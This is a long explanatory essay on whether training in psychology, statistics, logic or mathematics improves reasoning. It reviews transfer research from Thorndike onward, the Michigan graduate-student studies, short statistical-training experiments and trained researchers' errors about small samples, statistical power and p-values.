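# Does training in psychology, philosophy or economics improve reasoning? Expertise, rationality tests and the Kahneman–Klein debate

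## What it would mean for training to improve reasoning

Psychologists study how people judge evidence, philosophers study argument, and economists study choice, so one might expect them to reason better than people who have studied none of these subjects. Researchers have been testing versions of that expectation for more than a century, with mixed results.

It is not obvious whether training improves reasoning. A person can know a rule and still fail to notice that a problem calls for it. Experience in some lines of work adds more confidence than skill. People who choose to spend years on logic or statistics probably differed from everyone else before they started, so their high scores may reflect who enrolled rather than what they learned.

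The question also covers three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. The most modest is that training improves judgement within the field. For example, a psychologist who has studied research methods will notice when an experiment lacks a control group, a comparison group that does not receive the treatment. A stronger claim is that training improves judgement on everyday problems, so that the same psychologist notices the same flaw when a neighbour credits herbal tea with curing a cold. The strongest is that training reduces bias in general, including errors the training did not cover.

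Psychologists call it transfer when people use something learned on one kind of problem to solve another kind. Vereeck, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Why Plato needs psychology*, call transfer near when the two tasks are similar and far when they are not. Judgement within the field a person trained in needs little transfer, while a general reduction in bias would need a great deal. Researchers who train people against one bias have to test for transfer separately. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) describes how they check whether the improvement carries over only to new instances of the same judgement or also to related judgements.

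### Right answers and tempting ones

To judge whether one person reasons better than another, a researcher needs a normative standard, meaning a rule of logic, probability or choice that determines whether an answer is right or wrong. In arithmetic, nobody disputes the standard. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

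The ball costs 5 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so the two together cost 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, and x is 0.05. Most people think at once of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Even people who solve the problem often think of 10 cents first. Frederick found answer sheets with 10 crossed out next to a 5, and none with the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 per cent of people would get it right, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent. Respondents did much better when he asked about a banana and a bagel that together cost 37 cents, with the banana costing 13 cents more. The algebra is the same, but no easy answer comes to mind. The bat and ball problem is the first item of Frederick's three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, whose other items also have a tempting wrong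 answer. Of the 3,428 people who took it, most of them students, 17 per cent got all three right and a third got none.

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer, often a good one but sometimes a wrong one. One heuristic is judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, describe a problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used to demonstrate this. In 72 of a city's families with six children, the births came in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl. How many families had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy? If boys and girls are equally likely, every exact order is equally likely, so the best estimate is also 72. Yet 75 of 92 people judged the order with five boys less likely. Judging by resemblance is a sensible way to tell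 a wolf from a sheep, but it fails here because looking mixed doesn't make an exact order more likely.

A cognitive bias is a systematic, rather than random, departure of judgement from a normative standard. Wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem, for example, cluster at 10 cents, whereas random errors would scatter on both sides of the correct answer, 5 cents.

Outside arithmetic, the standard for a correct answer needs defending. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) gave students problems about chance and evidence, and counted an answer as correct if a consensus of experts endorsed it. This may be circular, because a course taught by such experts should move students towards the experts' answers whether or not those answers are good. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this worry by pointing out that people who favour the experts'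 answers on such problems also tend to give the matching answers to uncontroversial questions about dice and similar devices, and score higher on intelligence tests.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), a joint paper on when expert judgement deserves trust, describes two research traditions with different attitudes to such judgement. Heuristics-and-biases research, the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman, studies errors of intuitive judgement, mostly through controlled experiments. Its researchers like to compare experts with a formal rule or a statistical model, and they expect the experts to do poorly. Naturalistic decision making, the tradition of the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, studies how experienced people such as fire commanders decide in real settings. Its researchers look for the cues that experts notice and novices miss, and they usually identify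 experts by their record of success or their colleagues' opinion of them.

### Formal discipline and Thorndike's experiments

The hope that study can train the mind as a whole is much older than psychology. Plato wanted statesmen to learn arithmetic because he thought it made even dull people quicker at everything else. Roman thinkers added grammar to the subjects believed to improve the mind, medieval scholars added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek. According to this doctrine, called formal discipline, learning an abstract system such as Latin, logic or mathematics strengthens the mind for other work, much as exercise strengthens a muscle.

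The American psychologist Edward Thorndike tested the doctrine. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. Before and after the practice, they also tried similar tasks, such as marking misspelled words or words with other pairs of letters. They improved much less on these than on the task they had practised. Of these other tasks, accuracy rose most for marking words with s and p, or with e and r, on the same style of page, where one of the two letters was familiar from practice.

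One subject, W, spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs and cut the time for a set of pages from 617 seconds to 431. On other parts of speech, W's time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who had no practice in between. These people were 5 to 14 per cent faster the second time, though they missed more words, so some of the trained group's gain in speed on related tasks probably came from having taken the tests before.

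Thorndike's explanation was that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements, such as a letter to look for or a habit of moving the eyes down a narrow column. Latin and geometry share few elements with most everyday tasks. In 1924 he compared school subjects by how much the pupils who took them gained on an intelligence test over a year. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) reports that French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small gains, and arithmetic, geometry and algebra with gains barely above zero.

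This is good evidence against the picture of the mind as a muscle, but weaker evidence against transfer of every kind. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, and many of their records come from one or two people. More importantly, marking verbs teaches no rule that anyone could use elsewhere, whereas a statistics course teaches that small samples mislead, whether of patients or of restaurant meals. Lehman and colleagues argued along these lines that the older thinkers were probably right about abstract teaching and wrong about which rules to teach.

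Psychologists still disagree about far transfer, which is when training on one task improves performance on dissimilar ones. Vereeck and colleagues report that Sala, Gobet and colleagues pooled the research on cognitive training programmes, such as working-memory exercises, and found gains on similar tasks. On dissimilar tasks, they found no gain after correcting for placebo effects and unpublished null results. A group of forty-eight researchers has argued that such programmes differ too much to study as one category. Lessons aimed at a particular error may transfer more widely than memory exercises. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) describes lessons meant to stop secondary pupils from seeing causes where there are none. The pupils also did better on a task that had a similar structure but content the lessons hadn't covered.

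### Telling training from selection

In 1982 a writer in *The New York Times* urged schools to teach Latin and Greek, because pupils who had taken them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admission test. Lehman and colleagues criticized this argument because able pupils are more likely to choose Latin, and schools that offer it are likely to have higher standards. A selection effect is a difference between groups that existed before training because different people chose the training or were chosen for it.

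An invented example shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose 100 students enter a university. Half would score 8 out of 10 on a reasoning test, half would score 4, and nothing they study will change their scores. Forty of the strong students and ten of the weak ones choose statistics, and the rest choose history. The statistics students then average (40 × 8 + 10 × 4) / 50 = 7.2, and the history students average 4.8. Studying statistics seems to add 2.4 points, although it changed no one's score. Suppose the ten weak statistics students then drop out before their final year. The final-year class averages 8 and the entering class averaged 7.2, so the course seems to add 0.8 of a point. A researcher would have to test the same forty students at entry and in their final year to find that their scores stayed at 8.

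Comparing experts with novices is the easiest design and the one most exposed to this problem. Cresswell and Speelman gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to people at an Australian university. Among first-year students with weak school mathematics, 26 per cent solved all three problems, compared with 77 per cent of academics in the mathematical sciences. But 71 per cent of first-year students on the advanced course also solved all three. These students already had most of the academics' advantage, from school or from native ability, although the test may have been too easy to show any later gain. Cresswell and Speelman acknowledge that the mathematicians may have had the skill before they began their training.

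A researcher can instead compare cohorts, meaning students at different stages of the same programme. This avoids comparing people who chose a subject with people who did not, but it doesn't solve the problem of drop-outs. Cohorts are more informative when they can also be compared with a group outside the programme. Hauspie, Duyck and colleagues (2024), in *Is studying latin associated with (Non–)linguistic cognitive transfer?*, tested 1,731 secondary pupils in three different years of school. The Latin pupils were already ahead in their first year, on intelligence as well as on language. Their lead was larger in the second year and smaller in the last, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Latin keeps improving mental ability. Only vocabulary followed the pattern expected from transfer.

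Retesting the same people is better still. For *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin*, Haag and Stern (2003) followed 208 pupils at academic secondary schools around Nuremberg, starting before any had begun a foreign language. Those about to start Latin and those about to start English did not differ in intelligence or grades. Four years later, pupils who had taken four years of Latin, two years or none did equally well on deductive and inductive reasoning. Those with four years of Latin were better at spotting grammar mistakes in German, which is near transfer and about what Thorndike would have predicted.

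People may also improve on a retest because they remember the test. Lehman and colleagues checked for this by testing 129 medical students twice, about six weeks apart, and found no gain. Repeating the Cognitive Reflection Test also barely raises scores. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) examined 14,053 people who took it up to 25 times and found that each further attempt added an average of 0.024 correct answers. *Adieu Bias* (2024) reports that telling people only whether they were right does little for their accuracy on the bat-and-ball problem, and argues that they need someone to explain how to reach the solution.

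Students also grow older between tests, so a retest needs a comparison group. Attridge and Inglis followed 82 English sixth-formers for a year, some taking mathematics and some taking literature without mathematics. On a version of the reflection test scored from 0 to 3, the mathematics students' average rose from 1.79 to 1.98 and the literature students' from 0.89 to 1.11. Both groups gained about 0.2, so the year of mathematics did not cause the gap between them.

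On a separate test of reasoning with "if", the two groups performed equally well at first, and only the mathematicians' answers changed. They became better at rejecting invalid inferences, but also more likely to reject the valid inference from "if a card has a T, it has a 7" and "this card has no 7" to "this card has no T". Overall, their answers moved closer to the logicians' standard, and closer still to a different reading, on which the rule is irrelevant to cards without a T. Whether they improved, and by how much, therefore depends partly on the standard used to judge their answers.

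Even this design cannot exclude every effect of selection, because people who choose a subject may be the ones who get most out of it. Random assignment addresses this by making the groups roughly equal in ability and motivation. Researchers can randomly assign students to an hour's lesson, but Attridge and Inglis note that doing so would be neither practical nor ethical when important qualifications are at stake. For the effects of whole degrees, the better evidence comes from retests with comparison groups. For example, Lehman and colleagues followed graduate students in four subjects at the University of Michigan and found that the gains depended on the subject.

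## Graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry

Graduate students in the four subjects at Michigan learn different rules of reasoning. Psychologists and doctors study causes that only sometimes produce their effects. Most smokers never get lung cancer, for example, and some people who never smoked do. Students in these fields therefore have to learn when a sample is too small to trust and when something other than the supposed cause could explain a result. Chemists mostly study reactions that come out the same way every time. Law students hear little about chance, but they often practice reasoning about permissions and obligations, such as what a tenant must do before ending a lease. Lehman and colleagues expected students to get better at using the rules taught in their own subject and to improve little with the others.

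Lehman and colleagues wrote a test that took 40 to 60 minutes and had four kinds of question. Three kinds tested statistical reasoning, methodological reasoning (whether a comparison is fair) and conditional reasoning (how to apply a rule with "if" in it). The fourth resembled the verbal questions in American graduate admission tests. They expected students in every subject to improve slightly on the verbal questions, which they used as a baseline.

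### A batting average, a police chief and a cholera form

One of the statistical questions is about baseball. Two weeks into a season, the leading batter usually has an average of about .450, meaning a hit in 45 per cent of his official turns at bat. Yet almost no major-league player has ever finished a season at .450. The test offered five explanations. Four involve a change, such as the batter feeling the stress of keeping up his record or pitchers trying harder against him. The correct explanation is that his early average may have been a fluke.

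Luck alone can put some batters at .450 early in a season. Suppose that 200 batters have the same ability, and each gets a hit 30 per cent of the time. After 40 turns, a batter needs 18 hits to reach .450, and the chance of getting at least 18 is about 3 per cent, so about six of the 200 will be at .450 or above. Over a whole season, luck mostly cancels out. The standard deviation of a batter's average, a measure of how far it typically strays from .300, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) = 0.072 after 40 turns and √(0.3 × 0.7 / 550) = 0.020 after 550. By then an average of .450 is more than seven standard deviations above .300, which practically never happens.

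This example involves two rules. Under the law of large numbers, a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble its population. Under regression to the mean, people who get an extreme score once tend to score closer to the average the next time, because luck usually helped make the first score extreme.

The methodological question concerns a police chief with little experience who is a friend of the mayor. The mayor defends him by pointing out that crime in the city has fallen by 12 per cent since he took over, and students must choose the fact that would most undermine this defence. The best answer is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two nearest cities of similar size, because those cities serve as a control group and did better without him. The chief's business contacts with organized crime are a weaker answer because they have no bearing on whether he reduced crime.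 A survey in which residents report 40 per cent more crime than police records show is also weaker, because the gap could have been just as large before he arrived.

In the conditional question, a health official at Manila airport has to check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. Each passenger carries a form with "entering" or "transit" on one side and a list of inoculations on the other. The official can see one side of four forms, which read "transit", "entering", "cholera, hepatitis" and "typhoid". The official needs to turn over the second form, because that passenger is entering and may not have had the inoculation, and the fourth, because that passenger has not had it and may be entering. The other two passengers cannot be breaking the rule, whatever is on the other side of their forms. To check a rule of the form "if p, then q", one has to look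 at the cases of p and the cases of not-q.

### What changed in two years

In 1983, Lehman and colleagues gave the test to new graduate students and to students starting their third year. Two years later they used a different version of the test to retest some of the new students, 77 in law, 87 in medicine, 24 in psychology and 18 in chemistry. They combined the statistical and methodological questions into one score because performance on the two kinds was correlated.

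On this score, the psychology students improved a great deal and the medical students improved clearly, while the law and chemistry students showed no significant change. Estimated roughly from the published test statistics, the average gain among retested students was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of individual gains in psychology, 0.33 times in medicine and 0.13 times in law. Comparing new students with third-year students in 1983 gave the same pattern.

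Verbal scores rose by 4 to 14 per cent in the four fields, and no field gained significantly more than the others, so the psychologists had not simply become better at taking tests. The retested students in all four fields had begun with similar scores on the statistical and methodological questions, so the psychologists did not start with an advantage. Age cannot explain the pattern either, because the students in every field were two years older when they were retested.

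The evidence on conditional reasoning is weaker. When students were retested, those in law, medicine and psychology had improved by between a third and a half of a standard deviation of individual gains, while the chemists had not improved. But third-years did not score significantly higher than first-years in any field. The differences between fields were not significant in either comparison, so the Michigan results do not establish that training in law improves conditional reasoning more than training in chemistry.

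The chemistry result needs the most caution. Thirteen of the 31 chemistry students had left by the retest, and they tended to have low scores. Lehman and colleagues point out that this should have made the third-year chemists look better than the first-years, yet the third-years did no better. That is a good reply to the worry about drop-outs, but only 18 students remained, and a study that small would have failed to detect a gain as large as the medical students' about three times in four.

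Lehman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of first-years and third-years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with only psychology and chemistry students. The psychology students gained less than those at Michigan. Looking for a reason, the researchers found that 35 per cent of the UCLA psychology students worked in natural-science areas, such as physiological psychology and animal learning, compared with 12 per cent at Michigan. They then separated these students from those in social, personality, developmental and clinical psychology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first and third years, adjusted for differences in admission-test scores.

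| Field at UCLA | Students (first year, third year) | Statistical and methodological | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-science psychology | 17, 15 | 40.5% → 64.2% | 32.7% → 51.6% |
| Natural-science psychology | 8, 9 | 47.4% → 36.1% | 53.3% → 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 31, 25 | 29.0% → 33.8% | 39.3% → 31.3% |

The rise from 40.5 to 64.2 per cent is the only clearly significant change within a single field. The social-science psychologists' gain on conditional questions just misses the usual threshold for significance. The apparent decline among natural-science psychologists comes from comparing eight people with nine different people, and could easily be chance. The split also deserves some suspicion because the researchers made it after seeing disappointing results. They warn that they found the difference at only one university and in a small group.

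If the split is real, the training may work partly by giving students practice in applying statistics to everyday life. Both kinds of psychologist study statistics, but social psychologists regularly apply it to people's ordinary behaviour. The two groups differed more on questions about everyday life than on questions about scientific studies. Michigan's medical school also gave its students this kind of practice. They read a pamphlet on statistics and many original research articles, and their teachers asked whether they would "pay" for a particular test on a patient with particular symptoms. The teachers also reminded them that smokers tend to drink coffee, so a disease that seems linked to coffee might really be linked to smoking.

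### Rules that people already half know

Law and psychology students got better at questions about "if" statements, though neither group learns much formal logic. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to what they call pragmatic inferential rules, which are abstract rules for common kinds of situation, such as needing permission, owing something or looking for a cause. These rules apply to any subject matter, but unlike the rules of logic they involve a purpose, such as catching someone who has broken a rule.

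The evidence for them comes largely from the card-selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, each with a letter on the front and a number on the back. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back. Most people get this card version wrong. The answer is A and 7, for the same reason that the Manila official turns over "entering" and "typhoid".

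An experiment by Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak suggests that people can reason well even without familiar content such as airports and forms. Cheng and Holyoak replaced the rule about letters and numbers with an equally abstract one, that anyone who wants to take action A must first satisfy precondition P. About 60 per cent of people solved this version, compared with 20 per cent for the original. They had no experience with action A, but they could draw on their knowledge of how permission works.

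Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues then tried teaching people to solve such problems, in experiments published in 1986. Neither an intensive session on the logic of "if" nor a university course in logic helped, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did, especially when people could see the rule in the problem as an obligation.

In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett suggests that rules are easy to learn when they improve on something people already partly know. This seems to be true of statistics. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) found that people use rough intuitive versions of statistical principles, particularly when chance obviously plays a part. By contrast, Nisbett thinks the less obvious implications of "if" are artificial, and that logic lessons have little in everyday thinking to build on.

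The claim that logic courses do not help now looks too strong. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, note that other researchers have criticized the task used in an earlier study of a logic course, which may not measure reasoning properly. Using a more sophisticated test, they found that a logic course improved abstract conditional reasoning in students who had some previous experience of logic, but not in beginners. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found that undergraduate logic courses improved performance on a range of verbal reasoning problems. The benefit may only be visible after more than one course, or with a different kind of test.

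A 1990 study by Lehman and Nisbett followed undergraduates through their degrees. Social-science students again gained the most on statistical and methodological questions, but natural-science and humanities students improved considerably on conditional questions, while social-science students did not. This is hard to reconcile with the graduate results, where psychology students improved on conditional questions and chemistry students did not. Nisbett also reports that taking a logic course did not improve undergraduates' ability to solve everyday problems about "if".

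These differences between disciplines are better evidence that training improves reasoning than the overall gain over a degree, which may come partly from growing older. A 1987 review of research on critical thinking, quoted in the Slate Star Codex blog post *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), found that final-year students probably think more critically than first-years, but could not separate the effect of college from that of maturing.

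### Twenty-five minutes with an urn of gumballs

Unlike a degree, a short lesson can be assigned at random. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave 347 adults and high-school students in New Jersey up to 25 minutes of training in the law of large numbers. One group read a four-page explanation of sampling, then watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 from an urn of gumballs, 70 per cent of them blue and 30 per cent red. A second group read three worked examples from everyday life, and a third did both. A fourth read only a one-sentence statement of the law with a brief example, and a fifth had no training.

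Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems, 15 of which called for the law of large numbers. In one, a student is choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first are happy and his friends at the second are not, but he gets the opposite impression from a one-day visit to each. A statistical answer is that a one-day visit is a much smaller sample of life at a college than his friends' experience.

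Untrained people gave statistical answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent after the gumball training, 54 per cent after the worked examples and 64 per cent after both. People who had read only the one-sentence statement did so 44 per cent of the time, so the training did more than hint at what the experimenters wanted to hear. Among statistical answers, the share that used the principle correctly also rose, from 54 per cent without training to 71 per cent with both kinds.

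The lesson transferred well, at least in the short run. The worked examples all dealt with things that people can measure, such as performance in sport, but the training helped just as much with problems about personal impressions, lotteries and slot machines. Fong and colleagues repeated this result with 166 university students. Some studied examples about chance devices and others studied examples about personal judgements, but students improved no more on the kind of problem they had studied than on the other kinds.

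Seven of the problems gave people an opportunity to criticize sample size wrongly, for example by dismissing a large sample as too small. Training made no noticeable difference on four of these. On the other three, about 16 per cent of trained people made the mistake, compared with about 10 per cent of untrained people. This drawback was smaller than the benefit of training.

A more serious limitation is that people took the test straight after the lesson, with the principle fresh in their minds. To address this, Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the law of large numbers with examples about either sport or ability tests, and tested some of them two weeks later. After two weeks, people did better on problems about the topic they had studied than on problems about the other topic. Even on the other topic, they did better than people with no training, so they had kept something more general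 than a memory of the examples.

Fong and colleagues had also tested students without their knowledge. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last, and said they were surveying opinions about sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The proportion who gave a statistical explanation, such as that his first season had been exceptional, rose from 16 per cent in the first week to 37 per cent in the last. On a question about early batting averages, it rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Answers to two other questions did not improve, and Fong and colleagues say they cannot explain why. The study had no comparison group of students who were not taking statistics, and some weaker students may have dropped the course before the last week.

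People often fail to use statistics because they do not notice that it applies. Fong and colleagues asked why a traveller who has a superb meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she returns. Only 5 per cent of students with no statistics course gave a statistical answer, compared with 80 per cent of a group of scientists, nearly all with doctorates. When the diner instead chose her dish by dropping a pencil on a menu she could not read, half of the untrained students gave a statistical answer. The pencil made them think of chance, though few properly explained why a single meal is weak evidence. The scientists were probably also more able than the students, so the gap between the groups overstates the effect of statistics courses.

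### Specific skills or critical thinking in general

The short lessons show that teaching can improve reasoning, which the graduate studies cannot show on their own because the students had chosen their subjects. The graduate test also covered much the same material as a psychology degree, and two of its three authors were psychologists.

Thompson, Rosenblum and Koslowski (1998), in *Is Formal Training Really Formal?*, ask what the psychology students had learned. Lehman and colleagues thought it was a general rule to look for other explanations, but psychology students also learn particular explanations that are often correct in social research. For instance, people who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't, and people who drop out may differ from those who stay. Thompson and colleagues taught some first-year students one of these problems and others only the general rule.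 In their preliminary results, students who knew a particular problem were more likely to consider it when reading about research. Those taught only the general rule did look for other explanations, but often suggested ones that did not apply.

The psychologist Nathan Kuncel (2011) made a broader objection in *Measurement and Meaning of Critical Thinking*, a paper for a US National Research Council workshop. He rejects the idea that people with doctorates in chemistry never learned to reason. Chemists have little use for the concept of a self-selected sample, because one mole of deuterium is much like another. They need the laws of thermodynamics, and if the test had covered those, the psychology students would have shown no improvement. Kuncel concludes that what people call critical thinking is a limited set of specific skills, each useful for some problems and useless for others. For example,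 he did not need the law of large numbers to install a closet organizer or fit out a garage attic for storage.

Kuncel also pooled the results of studies that used standard critical-thinking tests. The average correlation between two such tests was 0.41, lower than the average of 0.48 between a critical-thinking test and an ability test such as the SAT. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none.) If critical-thinking tests measured a distinct general skill, their scores should agree more closely with one another than with scores on ability tests. Low reliability explains some of this result, but Kuncel argues that it does not explain all of it.

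This is a strong objection to citing the Michigan study as proof that psychology makes people better thinkers in general, but a much weaker one to Lehman and colleagues' own argument that different subjects teach different rules. Kuncel accepts that these rules are valuable for judging research and following the news. A rule that helps people reason about police chiefs, restaurants and the choice of a college is specific in one sense, but it applies to much of ordinary life, probably more than the second law of thermodynamics does.

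Kuncel is more convincing when he says that such rules are often useless without knowledge of the subject. He cites an American politician who boasted that 82 per cent of American men with prostate cancer were alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 44 per cent in Britain. American doctors were finding the disease earlier, through screening, so the five years started earlier too. A man who will die of the disease at 70 counts as a survivor if doctors find it at 62, but not if they find it at 67. Death rates in the two countries were about the same. Someone who understands unfair comparisons could still miss this one if they didn't know how the two countries diagnose prostate cancer.

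The problems in the training experiments were also fairly easy. Fong and colleagues deliberately chose problems that some people can solve without training, and they caution that a short lesson may not help with Kahneman and Tversky's harder problems, which almost nobody answers with statistical reasoning.

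## Research psychologists judging small samples

The Michigan psychology students got better at fairly easy problems. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put harder questions about samples to researchers who had finished their training, at meetings of the American Psychological Association and the Mathematical Psychology Group. They reported the answers in *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), the first study in the heuristics-and-biases tradition. Kahneman and Klein describe the respondents as sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, and two had written statistics textbooks.

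### A result repeated with ten subjects

The main question described an experiment on 20 subjects that had confirmed the researcher's theory, with z = 2.23. The researcher now had to run 10 more subjects, and the psychologists estimated the probability that this second group, taken alone, would give a significant result on a one-tailed test.

Here z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, which is how far the average of a sample that size typically falls from the true average by chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. On a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, this requires z to exceed 1.645.

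Suppose the true effect is as large as the one in the first experiment. A group half the size has a standard error √2 times as large, so its expected z is 2.23/√2 ≈ 1.58. The observed z will vary around 1.58 with a standard deviation of 1. Since 1.58 is just below the 1.645 needed for significance, the second group will pass about 47 per cent of the time. When Tversky and Kahneman allow for uncertainty about the true effect, they get 48 per cent if every effect size was equally plausible beforehand, and less if there was already some reason to expect no effect.

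The median answer was 85 per cent, and only 9 of 84 respondents gave an answer between 40 and 60 per cent. An answer of 85 per cent would be right only if the true effect were about 1.7 times the observed one, and nothing in the question supports that assumption.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people apply the law of large numbers to small samples, and so expect even ten subjects to resemble the population closely. They jokingly called this belief the law of small numbers. A related mistake is to think that chance corrects itself. If the average IQ in a city is 100 and the first of 50 randomly chosen children scores 150, many people still expect the sample to average 100. The right answer is (150 + 49 × 100)/50 = 101, because the other 49 children are still expected to average 100.

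These respondents had certainly learned the rules that give the right answer. But they were asked what they thought, and a confident answer came to mind without calculation, as 10 cents does in the bat-and-ball problem. The mathematical psychologists gave practically the same median answers as the general audience.

### Explaining noise

Answers to another question show why experience may not correct the error. In the question, a doctoral student has tested 40 animals and found one surprising effect, with t = 2.70 (t is similar to z, but allows for having to estimate how much the animals vary). Nearly all the respondents wanted the student to repeat the study, typically with 20 animals. Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if the repeat gave an insignificant t of 1.24 in the same direction. The most common advice, from 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of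 the difference between the two groups.

The difference between the two results almost certainly needed no explanation beyond chance. The second effect was two-thirds the size of the first, and the difference between them was far from significant (t = 0.53). With only 20 animals, the student had little more than an even chance of a significant result even if the original estimate of the effect was accurate. A researcher who finds a cause for every disappointing replication never attributes one to chance, and so never learns how much results from small samples vary.

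The same expectation made respondents judge other people's replications harshly. In one question, a study of 15 subjects gives t = 2.46, and a second team repeats it with the same number of subjects. Most respondents would have called t = 1.70 in the second study a failure to replicate. Yet pooling the two studies gives a t of about 3, which is stronger evidence for the effect than the first study alone.

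Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that their respondents were representative, and they had no comparison group of people without training. Their results therefore can't show that learning statistics is useless for such problems, but they do show that people with a great deal of statistical training can still make large errors.

### Intuitions about power

A study's power is the probability that it will give a significant result if the effect is real and of a stated size. Bakker, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, surveyed psychologists who had recently published in any of ten journals. On average, the 291 respondents to the first survey typically expected a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between two groups, thought about 35 subjects per group sufficient, and wanted power of 80 per cent. A study with that effect and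 sample size has power of 35 per cent, and would need 105 subjects per group to reach 80.

One respondent wrote that 20 to 25 subjects per group is typically enough to detect a medium-sized effect with 80 per cent probability. The actual probability with groups of that size is between 34 and 41 per cent.

In the second survey, 214 psychologists estimated the power of particular designs. The table gives their average estimates, excluding extreme values, with the true power in brackets. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and each design splits the subjects between two groups.

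| Total subjects | Small effect (0.2) | Medium effect (0.5) | Large effect (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24% (9%) | 46% (34%) | 66% (69%) |
| 80 | 34% (14%) | 58% (60%) | 77% (94%) |
| 160 | 50% (24%) | 74% (88%) | 88% (over 99%) |

The psychologists overestimated power for small effects, as Tversky and Kahneman would have predicted, but underestimated it when both the effect and the sample were large. They seem to know that power rises with effect size and sample size, but not how steeply. When asked how many subjects a study needs for 80 per cent power, they said 124 for a medium effect, close to the correct answer of 128. For a small effect they said 216, but the correct answer is 788.

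In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (2017), Benjamin, Moore and Rabin found a similar pair of errors in experiments on coin flips. Participants overestimated the chance that short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated the chance that large samples would be close to balanced. So the law of small numbers is only part of what people get wrong about samples. Participants were paid for accuracy, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for their errors.

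In the second survey, Bakker and colleagues gave each respondent a single score based on whether they could say what power is, how often they did power analyses (formal calculations of power), and how they rated their own statistical knowledge. People with higher scores estimated power more accurately for medium and large effects, but not for small ones. In the first survey, those who said they used power analysis to choose their sample sizes had planned studies with 46 per cent power, against 42 per cent for the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. Publishing more papers made no difference either.

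Nearly everyone in this comparison was a trained researcher, so it provides little evidence about how psychologists compare with people who have never taken a statistics course. Only 26 per cent of those contacted finished the first survey and 13 per cent the second. Bakker and colleagues suspect that people who know about statistical power were more willing to answer, in which case psychologists in general would do worse than the respondents did.

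### Reading significance as yes or no

Researchers often misinterpret the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. According to 1cademy's *Example of Researcher Misinterpretation of p-values*, most of the professional psychologists in a 1986 study by Oakes thought that p = 0.01 meant a 99 per cent probability that the result would replicate. Even if the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one, an identical study has only about a 73 per cent chance of reaching the usual 5 per cent threshold again. McCammon notes in *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students* that psychology has by far the most studies of the problem, which may be the only reason psychologists look worse than researchers in other fields.

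Medical researchers have shown the same confusion with confidence intervals, which give a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In 1992 Hommes and colleagues compared two ways of giving the blood-thinner heparin and found an odds ratio of 0.62 in favour of injections under the skin, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.98. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A year later Messori and colleagues got an almost identical estimate of 0.61, but their interval, from 0.30 to 1.25, included 1, so they announced that they had reached the opposite conclusion. *How confidence intervals become confusion intervals* (2013) calls such conflicts false disagreements and advises doctors to compare the data instead of the authors' conclusions.

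McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, argue that statistical training may encourage this all-or-nothing reading. They surveyed authors from leading medical and economics journals and the editorial board of *Psychological Science*. They described a study in which patients in Group A lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and those in Group B 7.5 months, then asked which group lived longer on average, speaking only of the patients in the study. The answer is Group A whatever the p-value, because the question is only about these patients. Yet researchers were more likely to get it wrong when the p-value was above 0.05. They made the same kind of mistake when judging how future patients would fare, though less often when choosing a treatment.

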